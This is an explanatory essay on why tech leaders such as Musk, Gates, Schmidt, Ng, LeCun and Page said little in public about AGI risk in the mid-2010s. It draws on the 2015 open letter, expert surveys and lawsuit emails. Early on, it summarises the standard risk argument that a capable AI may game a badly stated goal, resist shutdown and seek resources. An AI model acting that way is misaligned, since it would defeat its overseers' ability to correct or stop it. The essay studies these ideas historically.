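# Why industry AI leaders said little about AGI risk in the mid-2010s

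## What industry AI leaders said in public about AGI risk, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2016, a handful of technology companies hired many of the world's leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Several of those researchers, and some of the executives who paid them, hoped the work would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Texts from those years also call this "human-level AI" or "strong AI". A few philosophers and computer scientists had argued for some time that AGI could endanger all of humanity, but few of the companies' leaders talked about where the technology might lead.

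AGI risk is the possibility that AGI, or a system beyond it, causes a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the main parts of the usual argument for this risk, which doesn't require the machine to be malicious. People find it hard to state a goal exactly. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is told to collect as much dirt as possible, its best plan may be to empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. A system that chooses its actions by how well they complete a task will also tend to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task while off. It will tend to acquire resources and freedom of action as well, because they help with nearly any task. Writers on the subject worry about these problems in a machine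 that can out-plan the people trying to correct it. They call a machine far more capable than any person a "superintelligence", and they use "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a machine might reach that level quickly by repeatedly improving its own design.

### The people and the dates

Larry Page ran Google, which he had co-founded. Eric Schmidt was its executive chairman, and Peter Norvig directed research there. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had spent decades on neural networks (learning programs loosely modelled on the brain), joined Google part-time in 2013. Google also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build general AI. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Yann LeCun at the end of 2013 to set up an AI laboratory. Andrew Ng led research at the Chinese search company Baidu from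 2014. At Microsoft, Eric Horvitz headed the main research laboratory, and co-founder Bill Gates was by then a part-time adviser.

OpenAI came last, and its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, a software executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who left Google to join, did much of the early work of building the laboratory.

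Five events mark out the period:

- Autumn 2012: Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky win a contest in image recognition, ImageNet, by a wide margin with a neural network. Companies begin to compete for people who can build such networks.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind and promises its founders a board to oversee ethics and AGI safety, whose membership stays confidential.
- Summer 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control.
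- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion.
- March 2016: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest living players of the board game Go, which many people had thought beyond computers.

### Musk and Gates

When CNBC asked Musk about his investments in AI in June 2014, he answered, almost in jest, that he liked to keep an eye on the field, and brought up the film *Terminator* (The Register, 2014). On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a gloomier message from the same day, in which Musk hoped that people would not turn out to be just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and is not needed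 afterwards.

Musk made his best-known remark about AI risk on 24 October 2014, at a symposium on aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Answering a question from the audience, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, thought that he spoke with unusual force, and headlines picked up his comparison of AI to summoning a demon. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him more fully, including his statement that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international.

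Gates followed on 28 January 2015, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). In a public question session on Reddit, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Gates expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". He took the same side in another Reddit session in March 2016, according to Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016).

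These were very plain public warnings from two of the most famous people in technology, but neither man ran an AI laboratory at the time. Gates had given up managing Microsoft years before, and Musk spoke at MIT more than a year before he helped start OpenAI. Altman's blog posts on the danger of superhuman machines also came before OpenAI, by about nine months, in early 2015. People outside the laboratories may have been freer to speak, or they may have known less. Schmidt took the second view. Asked in Stockholm in June 2016 about the warnings of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, he called both men brilliant but pointed out that neither was a computer scientist. He added that Musk had put money into OpenAI, which was promoting the kind of AI Schmidt was describing, as Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* reported. His objection about expertise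 has some force against Musk and Hawking, but none against the researchers who met in Puerto Rico.

### The Puerto Rico conference

In 2014, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and several others founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that aims to reduce large-scale dangers from technology. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) calls the event a "private conference" and names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its funders.

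The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference did not make it public until it was over. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described this as unusual. The organisers admitted no journalists and adopted the Chatham House Rule, under which people may normally repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) set out stricter terms. The organisers promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, saying they wanted candid discussion.

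Five of the eleven members of the meeting's scientific organising committee came from industry: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, Norvig of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft. On Sunday morning, Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people would create human-level AI. That afternoon's session covered whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, what its likely outcomes were and whether anyone could contain the resulting AI. Bostrom and Musk gave talks, and Legg sat on the panel. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, joined a discussion of law the next morning. The Institute later posted slides for thirteen of the seventeen talks, but not for Hassabis's or Musk's, although either man may have spoken without any.

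There is some evidence of how these people rated the prospect of AGI when they weren't being quoted. According to an explainer on AI risk that Pressenza reposted, most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The guesses are unattributed, and they don't show whether the researchers thought AGI was dangerous. Still, the result suggests that most of them did not regard AGI as a fantasy.

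### The open letter

The Institute published an open letter on 11 January, six days after the conference ended. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summed up its argument that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute, is short and very calm. Most of it recounts the field's successes, from speech recognition to self-driving vehicles. The signatories expect huge benefits and name two, an end to disease and to poverty. They also mention "potential pitfalls" but name none. They say AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and recommend more research to ensure this. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "human-level" or "extinction", and the signatories do not ask any government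 or company to stop doing anything.

The letter's signatories referred readers to an attached document, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted with input from people at the conference and later published under their own names. Its second half covers a subject the letter leaves out, systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. "Research Priorities" argues that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, and that even a small chance can justify some spending, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. It does not claim that such systems are likely. As a warning to confident sceptics, it recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the great nuclear physicist, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

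Russell and colleagues then discuss sealed environments for testing dangerous systems, designs that would let people shut a machine down without resistance, and the intelligence explosion. On the last subject, they quote an earlier panel of the main American association for AI, whose members were sceptical overall but wanted more research. Russell and colleagues thank Hassabis and Horvitz for feedback, and report that some people called the agenda "anti-AI" despite its caution.

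So the leaders who signed had put their names to a mildly worded page, which linked to another that discussed the alarming subject. Whether or not the organisers intended this, it let a researcher support work on AGI safety without saying that AGI might be dangerous.

Many industry leaders signed the open letter on robust AI research. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 signatories on the first day, including Horvitz, the three DeepMind founders and about half a dozen others at Google. *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), listing the earliest signatories in order, with LeCun eleventh and Hinton twelfth. By then nearly 7,000 people had signed. Nine of the sixteen industry leaders introduced so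 far are on the Institute's list of prominent signatories: Hinton, Norvig, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, LeCun, Horvitz, Musk and Sutskever. Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is also on the list.

Page, Schmidt, Zuckerberg, Ng, Gates, Altman and Brockman are not on the letter's list of signatories. Their absence is weak evidence about what any of them thought, because the list is a selection from thousands of names, and two and a half weeks later Gates used far blunter language than any in the letter.

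Signing the letter is also only weak evidence that someone was afraid of AI, though it does show that they accepted AI safety as a proper subject of research. Horvitz helped to organise the conference and was the third person to sign. In the same month, he recorded a video to mark a prize for his research, in which he raised the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, as quoted in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. Someone can support safety research and still think a disaster unlikely because they expect careful people to work on preventing it, and Horvitz did say that he expected the field to be very proactive. LeCun also signed the letter and dismissed the danger in public.

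Newspapers and websites read the letter differently. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened his report for the technology site CNET with a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind. The letter contains nothing like that. Anyone who had signed because of its moderate wording learned within a day that the wording had little effect on the coverage.

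On 28 July 2015, the Institute issued a second open letter, which warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), 20,171 people signed it, including 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics. The copy at Portside lists Hassabis, LeCun, Norvig and Hinton among the signatories. All four had also signed the January letter, which mentioned pitfalls without naming them. A general dislike of public statements can't explain why they named a danger in July but not in January. They may have thought weapons were a real problem and AGI a remote one, or they may have found it less risky to speak about weapons, which most of their employers were not selling.

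### DeepMind's founders in their own words

The letter was written for thousands of people to sign, but the three founders who headed DeepMind, an AGI laboratory, wrote their own essay for Edge, a website that asks a large group of scientists and writers one question each year. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think.

In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) write that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that the safety and ethics of AI were an important topic that everybody should think about very seriously. Some people had begun to predict that human-level AI might be just around the corner, to which the founders reply, "It's not." They blame Hollywood for the doomsday images in the media and consider the reality less extreme. They write that many hard technical problems remain and that solving them will take a generation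 of talented researchers, which will give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

The piece is hard to classify. The founders mention safety in their second sentence but never say what could go wrong. A reader new to the debate might think they meant privacy or bias, and would not guess that Legg had just sat on a panel about the intelligence explosion. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), written for the same collection, includes among its open questions when, if ever, machines will outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks. Edge clearly had no objection to plain speech on the subject, so the mildness was the founders' own choice.

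Their timetable of a generation, roughly twenty-five or thirty years, was short for people trying to calm excitement, and it was consistent with the guesses in Puerto Rico of AGI before 2060. The essay's tone is reassuring, but its forecast would alarm anyone who shared Bostrom's view of what AGI might do. Suleyman was more reassuring in a talk that June, in which he played down the danger.

### Dismissal and silence

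Schmidt was the most persistent public dismisser of AGI risk at Google. In December 2014 he told a *Financial Times* conference that certain fears were normal but also "to some degree misguided". Business Insider's *Google's Eric Schmidt Snarks At The Idea* (2014) applies this remark to fears of killer robots, and reports that Schmidt mocked the notion that AI could take over society while nobody was watching. ITPro's *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns* presents the same remark as a reply to people who worry about automation and lost jobs. The mockery is about a machine takeover on any reading, but the word "misguided" may not be, so it is weak evidence of his opinion on AGI.

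Schmidt was clearer at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, after Musk, Hawking and Gates had all spoken out. TweakTown quoted him as saying he was "certainly not worried in the next 10 to 20 years", because the field was still at an early stage. In March 2016, two weeks after the AlphaGo match, he told an audience at Columbia University that runaway computers were the stuff of movies (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). In June, he and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, published *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). They compared fears of a "hypothetical dystopia" to old alarms about electricity and the Kodak camera, but they also wrote that the doomsday scenarios were worth thoughtful consideration. They mentioned Google's research on ensuring that people can always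 interrupt an AI system, which is one of the topics in the attachment to the open letter.

The forecasts of Schmidt, Gates and the DeepMind founders hardly conflict. Schmidt saw nothing to fear for ten or twenty years. The founders thought that human-level AI would take a generation. Gates placed the danger a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. In public, they differed in tone and in whether they thought a problem thirty years away was worth raising yet. Sorting them into believers and sceptics by tone alone may misclassify some of them.

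Page came closer to silence on AGI risk. When he discussed AI with the *Financial Times* in late 2014, he treated it as an employment issue. He said computers would become better than people at many jobs and that "you can't wish away these things from happening", in a passage quoted by Business Insider. Silence is harder to interpret than the rest of the record because it can come from indifference, settled disagreement, or a wish to keep a strong opinion out of the press.

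At least eleven of the sixteen leaders put their names to a public statement between 2014 and 2016 that the safety of advanced AI deserved research or worry, so it is too simple to say that few spoke. These were the nine signatories, Gates and Altman. Schmidt's article, which conceded the point reluctantly, makes twelve. But it is hard to find the head of an AI laboratory who said plainly that the laboratory's own goal might end in catastrophe. Hassabis, who was trying to build AGI, wrote of subtle questions, while Musk, who called AI the biggest existential threat, was making cars and rockets.

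Some leaders said nothing about AGI risk, some used mild wording, as in the letter and the Edge essay, and others, such as Schmidt and Ng, openly dismissed the danger. Any of these could be either reticence, meaning saying less in public than one believes, or complete honesty. For example, someone who thinks AGI is centuries away and calls the worry silly is holding nothing back. Public statements alone aren't enough to tell which it was; that requires knowing what the same people said elsewhere.

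### Five explanations and how to test them

People have offered five main explanations for why the leaders said so little. The leaders may not have believed in the danger. They may have feared hype and ridicule, either for themselves or for a field that had twice lost its funding after promising too much. Their employers, their investors and the need to recruit may have discouraged them from speaking. They may have feared that talk of catastrophe would bring regulation. Or they may have taken the danger seriously and preferred to deal with it in private. Each explanation, if true of a particular person, should have left different evidence.

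| If this is the reason | Private words should show | Anonymous answers should show | Later behaviour should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the danger | The same doubts as in public, or no interest in the subject | Low odds of catastrophe, or distant dates for AGI | Continued doubt, or a change of mind tied to new results |
| Fear of hype and ridicule | Frank talk of AGI among trusted colleagues, with complaints about the press | More concern than the same group expresses under its own names | Open speech once respected colleagues have gone first |
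| Employers, investors and recruitment | Concern, alongside remarks about funders, hiring or company approval | A wide gap between anonymous and signed views among company staff | Open speech after leaving the job |
| Fear of regulation | Concern, alongside remarks about governments and lawmakers | Concern, together with opposition to early rules | Softer words before lawmakers, and openness once rules look unavoidable or useful |
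| Preference for private action | Concern, with signs of effort: contracts, boards, closed meetings | Concern, and support for expert oversight over public campaigns | Accounts of earlier efforts that other documents confirm, and open speech if those efforts fail |

Evidence of private alarm would narrow the explanations the most. A 2015 email in which a publicly dismissive executive worried about extinction would rule out disbelief as the explanation for that executive. It would not decide between the other four explanations, which all assume some concern. The reasons people gave each other at the time would be more useful for that than evidence of the concern itself. The Puerto Rico conference shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. It was held behind closed doors with a promise not to quote anybody, as one would expect both from people who preferred to act in private and from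 people who feared headlines about killer robots.

Anonymous surveys have a different limit, which is that they cover hundreds of researchers but hardly any chief executives. They can show whether a leader's silence was out of step with the field's views, but not what that leader thought. A leader may also have had several reasons for staying quiet, such as worrying about regulators in 2014 and recruits in 2016, or about both at once.

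Later behaviour is the easiest evidence to find, but it is also easy to misread. In 2023 Hinton, Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever, Altman and Gates all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gates had said much the same on Reddit eight years before. Hinton and Hassabis may each have held this opinion since 2015 and signed because speaking out had become easier, or they may have been persuaded by the eight years of progress in between. Only what they said around 2015 can show which explanation is right.

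## The view that they did not believe in the danger

The simplest explanation is that most of these leaders said little because they weren't worried. In 2015 the best AI systems could label photographs, transcribe speech and play old video games, and the people who had built them knew well how often they failed. Leaders who sincerely doubted the danger had little reason to bring it up. Ng, LeCun and Zuckerberg argued in public that the fear of catastrophe was mistaken. If they had secretly shared that fear, they could have declined to comment. Claiming that they did share it means accusing them of lying repeatedly by choice, which is a more serious charge than staying quiet.

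People can be unworried about AGI for different reasons, though. Some may think it is impossible, or too distant for anyone to prepare for usefully. Others may expect it within a lifetime but trust engineers to keep control of it. Still others may think machines might displace humanity, without objecting to that.

### Ng: too far away to work on

Ng explained himself most fully in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015. He said he did no work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did no work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might live on Mars and be dying from crowding and pollution. Ignoring the problem then would look callous, but he thought nobody could do anything productive about it now. He did think that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

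Ng expected human-level AI to take a long time because he thought it would need very different algorithms from those of 2015. He gave translation as an example. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in some other way, which nobody yet knew how to program. He thought the loss of jobs was a bigger worry. When the interviewer asked about sentient AI in forty years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer remarked that he hadn't really answered.

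Ng repeated his Mars comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people setting up committees on the danger, but did not want to sit on one. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

Ng's argument has two problems. His comparison with Mars works only if people will have enough time to solve the problem after it becomes apparent. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped write the research agenda attached to the open letter, later replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without thinking about what it would breathe. Ng also argued mainly against machines that become evil or conscious, while the usual argument for AGI risk requires only a capable machine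 with a badly stated goal. He may have sincerely rejected the danger shown in films without spending much time on the one described in Bostrom's book.

### LeCun, Zuckerberg and Etzioni: people will stay in control

LeCun also thought human-level AI was a long way off, but his main argument did not depend on this. In a Quora question-and-answer session in July 2016, he wrote that people turn violent, grow jealous and want resources for themselves because evolution built those drives into them. He argued that intelligent machines would have such drives only if someone built them in, and he saw no reason why anyone would. If somebody did build a dangerous general AI, he expected others to build a narrower one whose only purpose was to destroy it.

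LeCun disagreed with Russell and Bostrom, who expect a capable machine to protect itself and gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal. He thought a machine would have these drives only if people built them in, so people could leave them out.

Oren Etzioni had a related argument. He ran the Allen Institute for AI, a private laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft's other co-founder, Paul Allen, had set up. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his complaint that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very good at answering questions and never act on its own initiative. But Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, though not urgent.

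In early 2016 Zuckerberg, speaking in Germany, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". He also said that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that an AI disaster seemed far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. At a Facebook conference that April, he urged developers to choose hope over fear. On 27 April a colleague of the columnist Maureen Dowd emailed these remarks to Musk's aide Sam Teller and asked for a reaction. Musk replied through Teller that it would be foolish to assume such a powerful technology had only one edge. The exchange became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the federal lawsuit that Musk filed against OpenAI and its leaders in 2024 and that went to trial in 2026.

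Although the email was private, Zuckerberg's remarks were public, so the email doesn't show whether he spoke differently in private. In 2018 Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his home in November 2014, with LeCun among the guests, and that the Facebook side spent the evening trying to persuade Musk that he was wrong about the danger. The account comes partly from LeCun and dates from some years later. Still, they are unlikely to have arranged a dinner to talk Musk out of his fear if they privately shared it.

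Zuckerberg may have conceded more than he intended when he spoke of messing something up, because that was exactly what people worried about AGI feared. A leader who expects control to depend on careful work has some reason to talk about that work. Trust in engineers therefore better explains why a leader would offer reassurance, as Zuckerberg and LeCun did, than why one would say nothing.

### Page: machines as successors

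If Musk's account is right, Page was unworried for a very different reason. Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that Page had predicted at a meeting in 2015 that AI would bring utopia (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said he worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and that Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

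Musk had an interest in telling this story, since it makes him the defender of humanity in a lawsuit about who had betrayed OpenAI's mission. But Tegmark also heard the two men argue, and he described it in his book *Life 3.0* in 2017, years before the lawsuit. In his account, Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and would almost certainly turn out well if people didn't try to stop or enslave it. Page feared that paranoia about AI would delay this future. Tegmark also remembers the word "specieist". Musk had given Tegmark's institute money, so Tegmark isn't a neutral observer, but he describes Page's opinion with some care and at greater length than Musk does. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that more than thirty guests were at the party where the two men quarrelled, and that some gathered round to listen.

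The accounts give different dates for the quarrel. The *New York Times* places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places it in 2013. Musk has also described late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto, so the friends may have had the same argument more than once. The date matters for Musk's claim about OpenAI. Altman proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk by email on 25 May 2015, and on 24 June Musk agreed to an outline of its mission and governance. A quarrel in July 2015 may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but only an earlier one could have given him the idea.

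Page appears never to have given his own account in public. He very likely argued for a future of digital minds and called Musk a "speciesist". It is less clear whether he accepted that people might die out. According to the *New York Times*, he expected that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk took this to mean the end of humanity, but Page may have imagined something much gentler.

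If Tegmark reports Page's opinion correctly, Page took the prospect of AGI more seriously than Ng did and welcomed it. He would also have had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because few customers or politicians would like to hear the head of Google look forward to humanity's successors. So Page may have been both unworried and reticent, in which case his comments about jobs in the *Financial Times* in 2014 left out most of what he expected.

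### What researchers said anonymously

Anonymous surveys can test how common sincere doubt was, because respondents who can't be identified have little to fear from journalists or employers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and whether the result would be good or bad. The respondents thought superintelligence would follow within thirty years of such machines. But Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, where people might be expected to think AGI was near, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

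Etzioni wanted to ask a more typical group. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, sent his anonymous poll to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and important contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% more than twenty-five years, and 25% never. Etzioni presented this as proof that experts didn't regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

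In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked, and that more than half of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni had inferred that experts were unconcerned because they expected superintelligence to be more than twenty-five years away, which he considered beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was very concerned. By Etzioni's reasoning, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore the worst risks of climate change. They added that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

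Etzioni's published response did not address most of these points. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would settle the rest. The anonymous remark was ruder than almost anything the sceptics said under their own names, so at least some of the hostility to Bostrom's book was clearly sincere.

Walsh names Hinton and Norvig among the fellows who replied. Nobody has published their answers, but a few months earlier Hinton had told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, so he probably chose "more than 25 years". If he did, Etzioni's method would have counted him as unconcerned, even though he had also said in that conversation that he was hopeless about the outcome.

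Within weeks, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began a larger survey, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey was confidential, took about twelve minutes and offered a payment. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions would be no more likely to answer than others. The survey defined human-level AI strictly, as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

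| Survey | Date | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Question about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (31% of those asked) | 2040 | Yes |
| Etzioni's poll | March 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows (41%) | No such question | No |
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors (21%) | About 2061 | Yes |
| Walsh | January–February 2017 | 200 AI and 101 robotics experts | 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts | No |

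The respondents largely agreed with the sceptics that human-level AI was far off. They estimated an even chance of it arriving within about forty-five years. But when Grace and colleagues asked some of them the logically similar question of when machines would be able to do every job, the answer was 122 years. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion. A third of the respondents said they had thought about the timing only a little or very little.

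The median respondent gave human-level AI a 45% chance of a good or extremely good outcome in the long run, a 10% chance of a bad one, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one (the survey's example was human extinction). Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted it to give less.

The respondents read an extract from Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with the wrong goal could be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said the problem was not real. Yet 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Most respondents accepted that the problem existed but thought it could wait, which is close to Ng's position.

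These results are hard to reconcile with a field of frightened people who dared not speak, but they don't support confident dismissal of the danger either. A typical respondent, speaking candidly in public, would have said that AI would probably do a great deal of good, that human-level machines were decades away, and that there was perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction. Hardly any company leader mentioned that chance. Disbelief doesn't explain why a leader who shared the typical opinion would leave out something important.

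The surveys reveal little about particular leaders. Only 21% of the respondents to Grace's survey worked in industry, and the published results don't separate them from academics. The median respondent had been in the field for six years. Researchers who didn't reply had more citations on average, so the sample slightly underrepresents the field's most eminent people. The Future of Life Institute partly funded the survey, and Dafoe, one of its authors, was also a critic of Etzioni's. The detailed questions and modest results make it unlikely that either fact distorted the findings much.

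Later surveys had similar results. In 2019 another team surveyed 296 researchers, including some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the expected date of human-level AI had not changed significantly and that respondents were generally optimistic about AI's effects. Katja Grace led a much larger repeat in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The date by which they gave human-level AI even odds was earlier, at 2047, but the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

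### Microsoft's private emails

An email thread released in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* gives more direct evidence of what Microsoft's executives thought in private. OpenAI was using Microsoft's cloud computers to train programs that played the video game Dota 2, and in 2017 Altman asked for far more computing time, worth about $300 million at list prices. Senior executives debated the request in the thread from August 2017 to January 2018, according to Sherwood News (2026).

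Microsoft's executives were unimpressed by OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, although Musk was telling everyone that it was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Horvitz had suggested to Brockman that they work together on AI that extended human intellect instead of beating people at games, but he sensed little interest. According to GeekWire, he suspected that OpenAI had chosen the game partly to serve Musk's wish to show why everyone should be concerned about AI's power.

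Horvitz told the BBC in 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI. He showed the same doubt when he wrote privately to colleagues three years later. He treated alarm about AI as Musk's interest rather than his own, and the worst case he described to them was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Microsoft, and then share some big innovation with the competition.

On 12 June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Gates a message titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's other AI group while they seemed to be competing over game-playing stunts. "That was a mistake," he wrote. The scale of their ambition had impressed him, and he said he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead over Microsoft in training models, not about whether the models might be dangerous.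 A month later Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

The emails are good evidence that doubt about near-term AGI was sincere at Microsoft, because the executives wrote them to each other while deciding how to spend a lot of money. They are weaker evidence of what the executives thought about AGI risk. Nobody in the thread discussed whether AGI would be safe, but people rarely bring up extinction risk when they negotiate the price of computing. GeekWire also notes that the exhibits it examined were a partial record that Musk's side had selected. Silence in business correspondence reveals little about whether someone is worried. Gates had publicly warned about superintelligence in 2015, but according to Nadella, his advice in 2019 was that Microsoft should build its own AI and not bet so heavily on OpenAI.

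### Hinton, Bengio and motivated disbelief

Hinton does not fit any of these kinds of unconcern. Raffi Khatchadourian's November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at a meeting in London that year. Hinton put human-level AI no earlier than 2070 and said he was in the hopeless camp, because he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. He also saw little precedent for less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The phrase recalls Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and later said that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

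Disbelief can't explain why Hinton was so quiet. He was pessimistic, and he continued the work because he enjoyed it. This may have been easier because he was 67 and was speaking of a date when he would be over 120. The conversation appeared in a famous magazine eight years before he left Google and began to warn the public, so he had not hidden his opinion, though he had not campaigned on it.

Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, recalled in an August 2023 essay on his website that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years and had looked away from them. He thought this was partly because people want to feel good about their work. Bengio, who with Hinton and LeCun did much to make neural networks succeed, was mainly a professor in Montreal, although he co-founded a company, Element AI, in 2016. Hindsight may have affected his memory, but the admission is unflattering enough to deserve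 some trust.

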